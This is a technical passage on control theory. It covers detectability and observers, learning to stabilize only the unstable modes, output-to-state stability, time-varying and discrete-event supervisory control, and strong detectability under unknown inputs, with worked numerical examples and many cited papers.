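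Later work extends this approach but still needs internal data. *Data-Driven Observers Design for Descriptor Systems* (2026) covers systems whose equations include fixed constraints as well as dynamics, such as electrical networks. Under its assumptions, a rank condition on recorded states, inputs and outputs is equivalent both to detectability and to the existence of an observer. *Data-driven design of deadbeat observers for higher-order LTI systems* (2026) uses historical data to build observers whose error reaches zero in a finite number of steps.

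*Data informativity* (2019), an early paper in this line of work, shows that under certain conditions the missing states can be reconstructed from inputs and outputs, up to a change of coordinates. The test can then be applied to the reconstruction. But a mode that never affects the outputs cannot be reconstructed this way, because the data contain no information about it.

### Learning only the part that grows

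Suppose $A$ and $B$ are unknown, and the corrector has to learn to stabilize the system while it runs. The obvious procedure is to collect enough data to determine the whole model first. This takes about $n$ steps for a system with $n$ state variables, and in an unstable system the deviation keeps growing in the meantime. With 128 state variables and a growth factor of 1.2 per step, a deviation becomes about 14 billion times larger before the correction starts.

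Stable modes die out by themselves, so the corrector may not need to learn them. Hu, Wierman and Qu (2022), in *On the Sample Complexity of Stabilizing LTI Systems on a Single Trajectory*, turned this idea into a procedure for a noise-free system whose full state the corrector can measure. (LTI stands for linear time-invariant, the kind of system discussed so far.) With $k$ unstable modes, it takes on the order of $k \log n$ steps:

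1. The corrector does nothing for a while. The growing modes outgrow the others, and the state lines up with their patterns. In the example, what is left of a wall disturbance shrinks by a quarter per step relative to the growing mode, since $0.9/1.2 = 0.75$.
2. It records the next $k$ states, which give the directions of the growing patterns, and fits a small $k \times k$ matrix to the motion along them.
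3. It pushes on the inputs one at a time and records how far each push has moved the growing modes $\tau$ steps later.
4. From then on it corrects only once every $\tau$ steps. Each push also excites stable modes that the corrector has not modelled, and the pause gives them time to fade.

The starting state is random, so with probability 1 every growing mode starts at a nonzero value. A growing mode that started at exactly zero would not appear in the record.

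The guarantee also requires that the stable modes decay fast enough compared with the growth. With factors ordered from largest to smallest, the condition is $|\lambda_1|^2\,|\lambda_{k+1}| < |\lambda_k|$, where $\lambda_{k+1}$ is the slowest stable factor. *Learning to Stabilize Unknown LTI Systems on a Single Trajectory* (Zhang, Nakahira and Qu, 2024) weakens this to $|\lambda_1|\,|\lambda_{k+1}| < 1$. With one growing mode the two conditions are the same, and the example fails them because $1.2 \times 0.9 = 1.08$. To meet them, the wall's factor would have to be below 0.83. The method might still work on the example, but the theorems don't cover it because a stable mode that the corrector was supposed to be able to ignore decays too slowly.

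The 2024 paper also allows noise and fewer inputs than unstable modes. With noise, $k$ consecutive states no longer give the directions exactly, so the corrector takes a longer record and extracts the $k$ dominant directions by a singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into independent directions ranked by strength. The method requires the value of $k$ or an overestimate. In a simulation with 128 state variables, 4 unstable modes and 3 inputs, it stabilized the system in far fewer steps than two methods that must learn the whole model before acting, which takes at least 128 steps. In repeated trials, the number of steps needed to stabilize the system grew no faster than the logarithm of its size.

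Both methods project the state onto the growing patterns, so a decaying deviation can look like a growing one. In the example, if the wall is 10 units too warm and the reaction is exactly on target, the projection onto the pattern (21, 30, 35) looks like a growing mode with $x_1 = 2.9$, and the corrector would cool the reaction unnecessarily. *Learning Stabilizing Policies via an Unstable Subspace Representation* (Toso, Ye and Anderson, 2025) instead uses feedback from the weighted sums that belong to the growing factors. For the factor 1.2, that sum is $x_1$ alone, so it doesn't include the wall's temperature. The full system is then stable if the small system of growing modes is stable, with no extra condition on how fast the rest decays.

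The method also avoids fitting a model of the growing modes. The corrector improves its gains by trial, varying them slightly and comparing the costs of the resulting runs. This normally requires a starting rule that already stabilizes the system. The method instead begins by discounting future costs so heavily that doing nothing is good enough as a starting rule, which in the example means a discount factor below $1/1.44$, or 0.69 per step. The corrector then raises the discount factor towards 1 in stages, readjusting the gains each time. The number of samples per input scales with $k^2$ instead of $n^2$, so for 128 variables and 4 unstable modes it is about 1,000 times smaller, ignoring constants and logarithms.

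That comparison leaves out the work of finding the weighted sums. The engineers must start the system from a unit deviation in each state variable in turn and record the full state one step later, which takes 128 short experiments for 128 variables. Each result is one column of $A$, so by the end they have the whole matrix and could simply check the factors of the stable part. The procedure can't be used on equipment where nobody can set the starting state at will.

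### When the corrector sees only the outputs

So far the corrector has measured every state variable. The 2025 paper by Zhang and colleagues, the source of the small-gain condition above, does not require this. Its corrector learns only the unstable component, from how the outputs respond to the inputs.

Using delayed responses separates this component from the stable one. In the example, one unit push on the valve makes the thermometer read 0, 1, 1.70, 2.29 and 2.87 over the next five steps. The 0.5 mode still affects these readings, so their successive ratios are 1.70, 1.35 and 1.25. By steps 11 and 12, the readings are 8.84 and 10.61, with a ratio of 1.2001. A corrector that uses only late responses therefore picks up almost nothing except the growing mode.

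In general, the corrector makes many runs with random inputs, each starting from the zero state, and estimates the responses by least squares. It arranges the responses from some delay $m$ onwards in a *lifted Hankel matrix*, in which each row is the previous row shifted by one time step. The stable modes have nearly vanished by then, so the matrix is close to one of rank $k$, the number of growing modes, and the corrector keeps only the $k$ strongest directions. It can find $k$ from the matrix because the first $k$ singular values (the strengths of the directions) grow with $m$ while the rest shrink. The corrector uses the $k$ directions to build a small model of the growing modes, then designs a controller for this model with enough margin to tolerate the stable part.

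The total number of samples grows with $k^2$ and doesn't depend on $n$, but it does depend on how close the factors are to 1. When the slowest stable mode sets the required delay, moving its factor from 0.9 to 0.99 makes the delay ten times longer and multiplies the number of samples by 100, even for a method that never learns that mode.

The simulations support the scaling under favourable conditions. Zhang and colleagues compared their method with two that estimate the whole system, using random systems with five unstable modes. Their method needed the shortest runs, and the required length hardly changed with the size of the system, whereas for one competitor it grew in proportion. However, they set the number of runs in this test at four times the number of state variables, $n$, so the total data still grew with $n$. In a second test, with run length fixed at 70 steps, their method needed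 the fewest runs, but it had little advantage when nearly all modes were unstable.

The stable factors in these tests were all between 0 and 0.5, so every stable mode died out within a few steps, unlike the wall. The unstable factors were between 1.1 and 2. At a factor of 2, a deviation grows by about $10^{21}$ in 70 steps, which is harmless in a simulation but rules out runs of that length on real equipment.

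The theorem's most important assumption for hidden stability is that the system is controllable and observable, meaning that the inputs excite every mode and every mode affects the outputs. The method learns only modes of this kind. With the 1.1 wall, the thermometer responds to the valve exactly as before, so the corrector builds the same matrix, finds one growing mode and arrives at the same controller, which does not stop the wall from heating up.

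## Applying the test to nonlinear, changing and event-driven systems

Both checks assume that every mode, including the hidden wall's, has one fixed factor. In real equipment, the decay rate may depend on the size of the deviation or drift with age. Software has no decay rates, because it moves between separate states such as "idle" and "running". The idea behind the two checks still applies in all these cases, but the rank calculation mostly doesn't.

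### When the size of the deviation matters

Suppose the insulation gives off more heat the further the wall is from normal. With the reaction on target, the wall follows

$$h(t+1) = 0.9\,h(t) + 0.001\,h(t)^3$$

At each step the deviation is multiplied by $0.9 + 0.001h^2$, which is below 1 as long as $h$ is below 10 in size.

| Step | 0 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $h$, starting at 9 | 9.00 | 8.83 | 7.90 | 6.20 | 5.44 |
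| $h$, starting at 11 | 11.00 | 11.23 | 13.06 | 27.98 | 146.8 |

*Linearization* replaces the rule with its best straight-line approximation near a resting point. At $h = 0$ the cubic term drops out, leaving a factor of 0.9, so the system passes the detectability test. When every hidden factor of the linearized system is below 1, as it is here, sufficiently small hidden deviations die out, but the linearized system can't be used to determine how small they must be.

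The correction can also push the wall over its limit. In the observer design from the earlier table, with the cubic term added to the wall and the reaction starting one unit too high, a wall that starts at 8 rises to 9.7 and then recovers. A wall that starts at 9 passes 10 at step 3 and diverges. The thermometer settles in exactly the same way in both runs.

Linearization can also be too pessimistic. If the wall follows $1.1h - 0.001h^3$, it fails the test at zero, but its deviation settles at 10 or −10 instead of growing without limit. When the factor is exactly 1, linearization doesn't show whether the wall recovers. A wall that follows $h/(1+|h|)$ goes from 10 to 0.91 in one step and to 0.01 after 100 steps, whereas one that follows $h + 0.001h^3$ never recovers.

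### Output-to-state stability

Sontag and Wang (1997), in *Output-to-state stability and detectability of nonlinear systems*, proposed a definition that needs no linearization. A system without inputs is *output-to-state stable* if, for every starting state and every time $t$,

$$|x(t)| \le \beta\bigl(|x(0)|,\,t\bigr) + \gamma\Bigl(\max_{s\le t}|y(s)|\Bigr)$$

The function $\beta$ accounts for the effect of the starting state. It increases with the size of the starting deviation and, for any given start, falls to zero over time. The function $\gamma$ is zero at zero and increases with the largest output so far. If all outputs are zero, only $\beta$ remains, so the state must go to zero.

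In the original linear example, the thermometer follows $x_2(t) = x_1(t-1) + 0.5\,x_2(t-1)$. If no reading up to step $t$ has exceeded $Y$ in size, $x_1$ cannot have exceeded $1.5Y$ at any earlier step. Adding up its effects on the wall gives

$$|h(t)| \le 0.9^t\,|h(0)| + 7.5\,Y$$

So if the thermometer has always stayed within 0.2 of normal, the wall is within 1.5 of normal once its starting deviation has faded. This bound assumes that only the reaction heats the wall, because the readings do not limit the effect of an unrecorded heat source. The cubic wall is not output-to-state stable, since $h$ grows from 11 while every reading is zero.

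Systems with inputs need a third term that increases with the largest input so far. Without it, the definition would wrongly reject the earlier case in which the corrector held the thermometer at zero while the reaction and the inputs both grew. The definition with this term is called *input-output-to-state stability*. Krichman, Sontag and Wang, in *Input-Output-to-State Stability*, explain why it isn't enough to require that the state die out when inputs and outputs are exactly zero. Suppose a hidden variable is multiplied by $0.9 + |y|$ at each step, where $y$ is the reading. The variable decays when the reading is zero, but if the reading stays at 0.2, the variable grows by a tenth per step without limit. In a fixed linear system with finitely many variables, a bounded reading can't have this effect on a hidden part that decays on its own.

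To prove the property, an engineer can look for a stored quantity, as in the dissipativity argument, that falls at each step except for an allowance that depends on the inputs and outputs. Krichman and colleagues proved that such a quantity exists if and only if the system has the property. For the cubic wall, the obvious candidate $h^2$ falls only while $|h| < 10$. They also proved that the property is equivalent to the existence of a *norm-estimator*, a running calculation that eventually gives an upper bound on the size of the state. In the linear example,

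$$p(t+1) = 0.9\,p(t) + 0.5\,\bigl|x_2(t+1) - 0.5\,x_2(t)\bigr|$$

gives such a bound on $|h|$, apart from an error that shrinks by a tenth per step. A corrector can compare $p$ with the level at which the wall cracks, but the calculation still requires knowing the 0.9.

Bounding the size of the state is easier than estimating the state. In a linear system, the difference between two runs is also a possible run, so comparing every run with zero covers all pairs of runs. In a nonlinear system, the difference need not be a possible run, so the bound must hold for the difference between any two runs. Allan, Rawlings and Teel proved in *Nonlinear Detectability and Incremental Input/output-to-state Stability* (2020) that every system with a robustly stable estimator has this stronger property, but left open whether every system with the property has such an estimator.

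*Smooth output-to-state stability for multistable systems on compact manifolds* (Forni and Angeli, 2022) adapts the definition to systems with several resting states. Small outputs then guarantee only that the state ends up near one of them. The wall that settles at 10 or −10 is a simple example, because the thermometer reads zero in both states.

For linear systems with finitely many variables, output-to-state stability is equivalent to detectability. In *From detectability of abstract linear systems to exponential output-to-state stability and back*, Chen, Mironchenko and Wirth (2026) showed that this equivalence can fail in infinitely many dimensions, where a state can be, for instance, the temperature at every point of a wall. They constructed output-to-state stable systems for which no observer of the usual form has an error that decays at a uniform exponential rate. The equivalence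 still holds if only finitely many dimensions fail to decay and the rest decay exponentially. Ordinary heat conduction in a wall of finite size meets this condition.

### When feedback from the outputs still works

If the linearized system passes both checks, the linear design also steadies the nonlinear system, provided that all deviations start small enough. For large deviations, passing both checks is no longer enough. Teel and Praly (1994), in *Global stabilizability and observability imply semi-global stabilizability by output feedback*, give the example

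$$\dot x_1 = x_2, \qquad \dot x_2 = x_2^{\,n} + u, \qquad y = x_1$$

where the dot means rate of change. The measured output determines $x_2$, and the input acts on it directly. Yet if $n$ is 3 or more, no continuous controller with finitely many internal variables can steady this system from every starting state. With $n = 3$, no input and $x_2$ starting at 10, $x_2$ becomes infinite after 0.005 time units. In that time $x_1$ moves by only 0.1, so the one measured variable hardly changes. Mazenc, Praly and Dayawansa (1994), in *Global stabilization by output feedback*, identified this kind of escape as a main obstacle and called it "unboundedness unobservability".

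Teel and Praly proved that a weaker goal is achievable under two assumptions. For any bounded set of starting states, however large, there is a controller that uses only the outputs and brings the system to rest from every state in the set. The first assumption is that some smooth control rule that uses the full state brings the system to rest from every starting state. The second is that the state can be calculated from the output, the input and finitely many of their derivatives, whatever the input is.

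Teel and Praly's controller estimates the output's rates of change with an observer whose gains are very high. These estimates can be far off at first and could drive the input to extremes, so the controller caps the estimated state at the largest size the true state could have reached from the chosen set. Teel and Praly say the result's practical interest is unclear because of the high gains, which also amplify sensor noise.

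The second assumption is a nonlinear form of observability, so the theorem doesn't cover a system with a hidden wall. Output-to-state stability serves a different purpose here, ruling out hidden escapes. *Global asymptotic stabilization by output feedback under a state norm detectability assumption* extends Teel and Praly's result to all starting states if the size of the state is detectable. Astolfi and Praly (2006) reached a similar conclusion for estimation alone in *Global complete observability and output-to-state stability...*.

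### When the hidden part changes with time

If ageing raises the wall's factor from 0.90 by 0.01 a month, the factor reaches 1 after ten months, and the thermometer readings do not show this.

A system that is losing stability recovers more slowly from small disturbances, so researchers in several fields look for early warnings of such a change in the system's fluctuations. If random disturbances act on the wall at each step, then as the factor rises from 0.90 to 0.99, each value of $h$ becomes more like the last, and the steady-state variance grows from 5.3 to about 50 times that of a single disturbance. These signals appear only in measured variables that the weakening mode affects, so the thermometer readings would not contain them.

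The wall therefore needs repeated inspections, and the time until the next one depends on the remaining margin:

$$\text{months until the next inspection} \le \frac{1 - \text{measured factor} - \text{measurement error}}{\text{fastest possible rise per month}}$$

With a measurement error of 0.01 and a rise of at most 0.01 a month, a measured factor of 0.90 leaves nine months before the true factor could reach 1. If the wall ages at the maximum rate and engineers inspect it every three months, they measure 0.90, 0.93, 0.96 and 0.99, which leave nine, six, three and zero months. They need to start the repair before the last inspection. If the wall must also decay fast enough to avoid harm, the limit is lower than 1 and each inspection leaves less time.

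This schedule works because the change is slow. If a system changes quickly, testing it at every step can still miss an instability. Suppose two hidden variables $a$ and $b$ each keep half their value at every step. On odd steps, $b$ also adds twice its value to $a$, and on even steps, $a$ adds twice its value to $b$. Both factors are always 0.5, so the hidden part passes every test. But if $b$ starts at 1 and $a$ at 0, $b$ is 4.25 after two steps and about 19 after four. The test has to use the product of the matrices over the full two-step cycle, whose larger factor is 4.49.

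Anderson and Moore extended both conditions to systems that change over time in *Detectability and Stabilizability of Time-Varying Discrete-Time Linear Systems*. The definition that Tranninger, Seeber and colleagues (2020), in *Uniform Detectability of Linear Time Varying Systems with Exponential Dichotomy*, use is that there must be an observer, with bounded gains that may vary over time, whose error $e$ satisfies

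$$|e(t)| \le K\,e^{-\mu(t-t_0)}\,|e(t_0)|$$

with the same constants $K$ and $\mu > 0$ for every starting time $t_0$. The definition covers all future times. The ageing wall fails it from the first day if its factor eventually stays at 1 or above, although a test on that day gives 0.90.

The words "for every starting time" also matter for the sensors. *Detectability via observability in a nonuniform framework* (2025) distinguishes *complete* observability, where the readings from any starting time eventually determine the state, from *uniform complete* observability, where one fixed length of time is always enough. Suppose the thermometer works only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. Another reading always comes, but the gaps keep growing, and between steps 64 and 128 the reaction multiplies any error in the estimate by about 117,000.

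Tranninger and colleagues assume that the state splits into a part that always decays and a part that always grows, with a uniform bound on the rate of each. They prove that such a system is detectable if and only if the growing part is uniformly completely observable. This condition is the time-varying equivalent of checking only the modes with a factor of 1 or more.

Short sensor failures can be dangerous even if the system is detectable in the long run. *Temporal and One-Step Stabilizability and Detectability of Time-Varying Discrete-Time Linear Systems* develops measures of how unstable the corrected system can become during a temporary loss of sensing or control. In the example, if the thermometer fails for ten steps and the corrector leaves the valve alone, the reaction's deviation grows by a factor of 6.2. If the input can't exceed 1 in size, the corrector can recover only from deviations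 below 5, so the deviation must be below 0.81 when the thermometer fails for recovery to be possible.

Lee (2009), in *Inequality-Based Properties of Detectability and Stabilizability of Linear Time-Varying Systems*, showed that an observer's gains can depend on only the system's past and present coefficients, while stabilizing feedback can depend on present and future ones. Feedback designed this way requires a forecast of how the system will change.

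A nonlinear system also becomes a changing linear one if the corrector linearizes it again at each moment along its path, as weather forecasters do when they combine a model with observations. *A detectability criterion and data assimilation for non-linear differential equations* (Frank and Zhuk, 2017) replaces factors with *Lyapunov exponents*, which are average rates of growth along the path. A negative exponent means decay. The method needs at least as many independent measurements as there are exponents of zero or more, and they must regularly pick up the directions that don't decay. A fixed linear system can need fewer, because one sensor can be enough for several growing modes if their factors differ. The method's guarantee assumes a perfect model, readings without noise and a small initial error. In simulations of two standard nonlinear test models, the error still shrank exponentially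 with incomplete and noisy readings.

### Systems that move by events

Programs, production lines and communication protocols are *discrete-event systems*, which move from one named state to another when an event occurs. Murray Wonham, whose 1967 paper was the source of the weaker linear conditions, founded *supervisory control* for these systems with Peter Ramadge in the 1980s. A supervisor observes some of the events and can block some of them, but it cannot make events happen. A monitoring program that reads a log and grants or refuses permissions works in much the same way.

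Consider a machine that installs updates on a server:

| State | What can happen next |
|---|---|
| Idle | *fetch* leads to Fetched |
| Fetched | *alter* leads to Altered, *install* to Running, *discard* to Idle |
| Altered | *install* leads to Failed, *discard* to Idle |
| Running | *finish* leads to Idle |
| Failed | nothing |

The event *alter* means that another process damages the fetched copy. The supervisor can't observe or block *alter*, but it observes all other events and can block *fetch*, *install* and *discard*. The required behaviour is the set of all event sequences that never reach Failed.

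Let $L$ be the set of all sequences the machine can produce and $K$ the set of allowed ones, including all their beginnings. Two conditions determine whether a supervisor can enforce exactly $K$:

- **Controllability:** no event that the supervisor can't block leads out of $K$. If $s$ is in $K$, $\sigma$ is an unblockable event and $s\sigma$ is in $L$, then $s\sigma$ is in $K$.
- **Observability:** sequences that look the same to the supervisor never require different decisions. If $s$ and $s'$ are in $K$ and look the same, $\sigma$ is a blockable event, $s\sigma$ is in $K$ and $s'\sigma$ is in $L$, then $s'\sigma$ is in $K$.

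Feng Lin and Wonham solved the problem of when a supervisor exists under both constraints in *On observability of discrete-event systems* (1988).

The machine meets the controllability condition, because only *install* leads to Failed and the supervisor can block it. It fails the observability condition, because the supervisor cannot distinguish "fetch" from "fetch, alter", but should allow *install* after "fetch" and block it after "fetch, alter". No supervisor can do both. A checksum that reveals *alter* would solve the problem. If updates instead installed themselves after a delay, the supervisor could not block *install*, and the machine would fail the controllability condition even with a checksum. The supervisor could then prevent failures only by blocking *fetch*.

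An unregistered event is harmless if no decision depends on it. Suppose the machine may also compress the fetched copy without the supervisor registering it, and installation works equally well either way. The supervisor then has no record of whether the copy is compressed, but the event doesn't affect the observability condition. As with detectability, the supervisor needs only part of the information. However, a hidden fault in such a machine doesn't fade with time. An altered copy stays altered until *discard* removes it.

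A computer can check the observability condition by following pairs of histories that look the same and searching for a conflict. Schmidt's *Supervision Under Partial Observation* gives the size of the search as $|Y|^2|X|$, where $Y$ is the set of allowed states and $X$ the set of all states. For the update machine this is $4^2 \times 5 = 80$ combinations, plus one for a conflict. But the number of states multiplies when components run side by side, so twenty such machines together have about 95 trillion states.

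If the required behaviour fails the observability condition, there may be no single best substitute. Suppose the supervisor still couldn't register *alter* but could block it by locking the fetched copy. It could then either lock every copy and allow installation, or leave copies unlocked and never allow installation. Both options are safe, but each allows something that the other blocks, and no safe supervisor can allow everything that both do. The lecture slides *EE6226 Discrete Event Dynamic Systems* describe two ways around this. One is to specify the minimum behaviour that the supervisor must allow and the maximum that it may allow, and to accept any supervisor in between. The other is to require *normality*, which means that the registered events alone show whether a history is allowed. There is always a largest normal behaviour, but it can be very restrictive.

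*Relative Observability of Discrete-Event Systems and its Supremal Sublanguages* (Cai, Zhang and Wonham, 2013) introduced a condition stronger than observability but weaker than normality. Like normality, it guarantees a largest behaviour, generally a bigger one than normality allows. For the update machine, this condition and normality both lead to the supervisor that never installs anything.

Timing can provide the missing information. *Supervisory control of timed discrete-event systems under partial observation* (Lin and Wonham, 1995) extends the theory to events with earliest and latest times, and lets the supervisor force some events to happen. If nothing can alter a copy during the first five minutes after *fetch*, a supervisor that forces *install* within four minutes never installs an altered copy, even without a checksum or a lock.

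## Testing when the hidden part has inputs of its own

The tests so far assume that every input is known. In the example system the only input is the valve, which the corrector sets, so its effect cancels out of the observer's error. Most real systems also have other inputs, such as a leak, a second controller or a person. If the corrector neither sets nor measures one of these inputs, its effect stays in the error, and the state can grow without bound while the instruments read zero, even in a system with no hidden modes.

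Two variables are enough to show this:

$$a(t+1) = 0.5\,a(t) + b(t) + d(t), \qquad b(t+1) = 0.5\,b(t) - 0.7\,d(t)$$

The instrument reads $a$, and $d$ is the unknown input. With $d$ at zero, both factors are 0.5, so every deviation dies out and the system is stable. Two successive readings also give $b$, as $a(t+1) - 0.5\,a(t)$, so the system is fully observable.

Suppose that $d(t) = -b(t)$ at every step. In the first equation $b$ and $d$ cancel, so $a$ stays at zero if it starts there. In the second equation the push adds $0.7\,b$, which gives $b(t+1) = 1.2\,b(t)$. From a start of 0.01, $b$ reaches 0.38 at step 20, 2.4 at step 30 and 14.7 at step 40, while the instrument reads zero the whole time. A system at rest with no push gives the same readings, so no rule based on the readings can correct one case without disturbing the other.

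The factor 1.2 arises only when the push follows $b$. It is not a mode of the system, so checking the system's modes would never reveal it. Darouach (2026), in *Strong Functional Observability and Strong Functional Detectability*, gives a smaller example in continuous time, with $\dot x = -0.5x + d$ and a sensor that reads $x - d$. When $d = 0$, $x$ decays. If $d = x$, the sensor reads zero while $x$ grows at rate 0.5.

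### Strong detectability and invariant zeros

Malo Hautus, after whom the rank test is named, dealt with this problem in *Strong detectability and observers* (1983). A system is *strongly detectable* if its state goes to zero whenever its reading is zero at all times, whatever the starting state and the unknown inputs. Ordinary detectability requires this only when the unknown inputs are zero.

The rank test needs one more block of columns. Let the unknown inputs enter the state through a matrix $G$ and the readings through a matrix $H$, so that $x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Gd(t)$ and $y(t) = Cx(t) + Hd(t)$. The known inputs drop out because the corrector can subtract their effect. With $n$ state variables and $p$ independent unknown inputs, the system is strongly detectable if and only if

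$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{bmatrix} zI - A & -G\\ C & H\end{bmatrix} = n + p \quad\text{for every complex } z \text{ with } |z| \ge 1$$

Yong, Zhu and Frazzoli (2013), in *A Unified Filter for Simultaneous Input and State Estimation*, state the test in this discrete-time form. For the two-variable system the matrix is

$$\begin{bmatrix} z - 0.5 & -1 & -1\\ 0 & z - 0.5 & 0.7\\ 1 & 0 & 0\end{bmatrix}$$

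Its determinant is $z - 1.2$. At $z = 1.2$ the second and third columns are identical, so the rank is 2 instead of 3 and the system fails the test.

An *invariant zero* is a value of $z$ at which the rank drops below its usual level. Each one has a combined pattern of state and push that is multiplied by $z$ at each step and gives a reading of zero. Here the pattern is $b = 1$, $d = -1$. If every invariant zero is below 1 in size and the rank is otherwise full, anything the pushes can hide decays to zero, and the system passes the test.

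The zero also appears in the transfer function from $d$ to the reading, which is $(z - 1.2)/(z - 0.5)^2$. This zero is part of the system, unlike the earlier one, which was part of the cancelling filter. It blocks a push that grows by a fifth per step.

Without unknown inputs, the matrix reduces to the one in the ordinary Hautus test, and its invariant zeros are the factors of the unobservable modes, such as the wall's 0.9. A system that passes the strong test therefore also passes the ordinary one.

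Where the push $d$ enters matters as much as the sensor. If $d$ acted only on $b$, with $a(t+1) = 0.5a(t) + b(t)$ and $b(t+1) = 0.5b(t) + d(t)$, the determinant would be 1 for every $z$, so there would be no invariant zeros. A reading that stayed at zero would then mean that $b$ was zero too.

A system with more independent unknown inputs than sensors cannot be strongly detectable, as Zhang, Ayoub and Sundaram point out in *State Estimation for Linear Systems with Unknown Inputs*. For example, if a second unknown input acts on $b$ in the original two-variable system, the first can cancel the effect of $b$ on the reading while the second moves $b$ to any value.

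### Estimating the state without the input

An *unknown-input observer* estimates the state of a system without knowing all its inputs. Niederwieser (2024), in *Unknown Input Observer Design for Linear Time-Invariant Multivariable Systems*, warns that the name may mislead, because such an observer does not necessarily estimate the unknown input.

One way to build it is to use the readings to eliminate the push. Suppose the instrument reads $b$ instead of $a$. The second equation then gives $d(t) = [0.5\,b(t) - b(t+1)]/0.7$, and substituting this into the first gives an observer for $a$:

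$$\hat a(t+1) = 0.5\,\hat a(t) + b(t) + \frac{0.5\,b(t) - b(t+1)}{0.7}$$

With the sensor on $b$, the error in the estimate of $a$ halves at each step, whatever the push does, so the system passes the strong test. By the ordinary tests, $b$ is still the worse place for the sensor, because $a$ never affects $b$ and so is unobservable. With the sensor on $a$, the system is fully observable but fails the strong test.

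The same elimination with the sensor on $a$ shows what goes wrong there. Solving for $d$ and substituting gives

$$b(t+1) = 1.2\,b(t) - 0.7\,a(t+1) + 0.35\,a(t)$$

An observer can run this equation, but any error in its starting value of $b$ grows by a fifth per step. The readings can't correct this error, because the elimination has already used all the information in them. In general, the invariant zeros remain as factors of the estimation error, and no choice of gains can move them.

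Woodford notes in *Robust Sensor Selection Strong Detectability* that an unknown-input observer that works for every push exists if and only if the system is strongly detectable, though its estimate may arrive late. In the version where $d$ acts only on $b$, $b(t) = a(t+1) - 0.5\,a(t)$, so the corrector can calculate $b(t)$ only one step later. No observer can do better, because a push on $b$ takes two steps to reach the instrument.

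To avoid the delay when $H$ is zero, the system must also satisfy the *matching condition*, $\operatorname{rank}(CG) = \operatorname{rank}(G)$, which means that every independent push affects the readings at the next step. *Observer design for systems with unknown input* assumes the same condition for its continuous-time design. The original two-variable system satisfies the matching condition, because $CG = 1$, but still fails the strong test, so both conditions need checking.

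In continuous time the observer may have to differentiate the readings, which amplifies noise. Hautus therefore also defined *strong\* detectability*, under which the state must tend to zero whenever the reading does. *On the existence of strong functional observer* (Di Loreto and Ébérard, 2025) shows the difference with a system whose unknown input is the quantity to estimate. If the reading is exactly zero, the input tends to zero. But if the reading is $\sin(t^2)/t$, which only tends to zero, the input keeps swinging between about −2 and 2, faster and faster. An ordinary observer, which doesn't differentiate the readings, has an error that goes to zero only under the stronger condition.

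Yong and colleagues designed a filter that estimates the state and the unknown inputs together from noisy measurements. They proved that its gains converge to steady values only if the system is strongly detectable. Without that property, no method can give unbiased estimates, even when there is no noise. The earlier test on recorded data also becomes stricter. *Data-Driven Observers Design for Descriptor Systems* shows that a stable observer matrix is enough when every input is known, but that unknown inputs require a further condition on the data so that they do not affect the estimate.

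Niederwieser found that every existing observer design restricted the structure of the system, needed the state to stay within known bounds, or used at least twice as many tuning parameters as there are state variables. His own designs for strongly observable systems avoid these drawbacks and, if the unknown inputs are bounded, give the exact state in finite time. He tested one on an aluminium rod, estimating the temperature along its length without giving the observer the rates at which heat flowed in and out.

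If a corrector needs only part of the state, we can apply the test to just that part. In one of Darouach's examples, unknown inputs can drive one variable to any value without affecting the readings, but the variable of interest decays at rate 2 whatever the inputs are, so the system passes the test for that variable. The other variable can still run away, so the estimated variables have to include every one that could do harm.

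### Two remedies

The first remedy is to add a sensor. If the instruments measure $b$ as well as $a$, the matrix gains the row $(0, 1, 0)$ and has rank 3 for every $z$. In the run above, the second instrument would show 0.01, 0.012, 0.0144 and so on. Measuring the push directly works equally well, because the input is then known and the system is already observable.

In large systems, the difficulty is choosing which sensors to add. Woodford proved that finding the cheapest set that makes a system strongly detectable is NP-hard, even if the system is stable, so no known algorithm solves the problem efficiently in all cases. Approximating the minimum cost to within a factor of $\log n$ is also NP-hard. Once the system is strongly detectable, however, an efficient algorithm can find the fewest extra sensors that remove the delay. Determining how many sensor losses a design can tolerate is also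 NP-hard.

The second remedy limits the push. Suppose $d$ is physically restricted to values between −1 and 1. Holding the reading at zero requires $d = -b$, which is impossible once $b$ exceeds 1. The table shows the same run with and without the limit. In the limited run, $d$ is held at −1 once $b$ has passed 1.

| Step | Reading, no limit | $b$, no limit | Reading, limit of 1 | $b$, limit of 1 |
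|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 20 | 0 | 0.38 | 0 | 0.38 |
| 25 | 0 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.95 |
| 27 | 0 | 1.37 | 0.14 | 1.27 |
| 30 | 0 | 2.37 | 0.62 | 1.38 |
| 40 | 0 | 14.70 | 0.80 | 1.40 |

With the limit, $b$ can reach at most 1 in size before the reading moves. The push can't drive $b$ past 1.4, because $b$ loses half its value at every step. Whether the limit is enough depends on how large $b$ must be to do harm. If harm starts above 1.4, the limit alone prevents it. If harm starts between 1 and 1.4, the reading gives some warning. If harm starts below 1, it can occur while the reading stays at zero, so the corrector needs the extra sensor or a tighter limit.

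An instrument with limited resolution allows a little more. Since $b(t) = a(t+1) - 0.5\,a(t) - d(t)$, readings that stay within $Y$ of zero and pushes that stay within $D$ guarantee that

$$|b(t)| \le D + 1.5\,Y$$

With $D = 1$ and $Y = 0.1$, the hidden part can reach 1.15.

Zhang, Ayoub and Sundaram studied this weaker goal in general. Like a norm-estimator, their observer gives only an upper bound on the size of the state, calculated from the readings and from limits on the starting state and the unknown inputs. Such a bound exists whenever the system is detectable in the ordinary sense, but it can be loose. In one three-variable example, it is 33 times the largest reading plus 41 times the largest possible unknown input, plus an allowance for the starting state.

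If a system fails the ordinary test because of a hidden mode that the pushes can reach, limiting the size of the pushes does not fix the problem. For example, if an unmeasured variable follows $c(t+1) = c(t) + d(t)$, a constant push of 0.1 per step takes it from 0 to 100 in 1,000 steps.

Neither remedy stops the push, so the corrector still has to counteract it. With both variables measured, it can compute each push one step late, as $a(t+1) - 0.5\,a(t) - b(t)$. If its own input acts at the same points as $d$, it can subtract the previous step's push from the current one, leaving only the change between them.

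### Accidental disturbances and agents

The strong test covers every possible sequence of pushes, including improbable ones. Suppose each push is random, independent of everything before it, and equally likely to take any value between −1 and 1, and the instrument can't distinguish readings within 0.1 of zero from zero. For the reading to stay in that range, $b + d$ must be within 0.15 of zero at each step. Whatever $b$ is, the chance of this is at most 15 percent per step, so the chance of it happening ten steps in a row is at most about one in 170 million.

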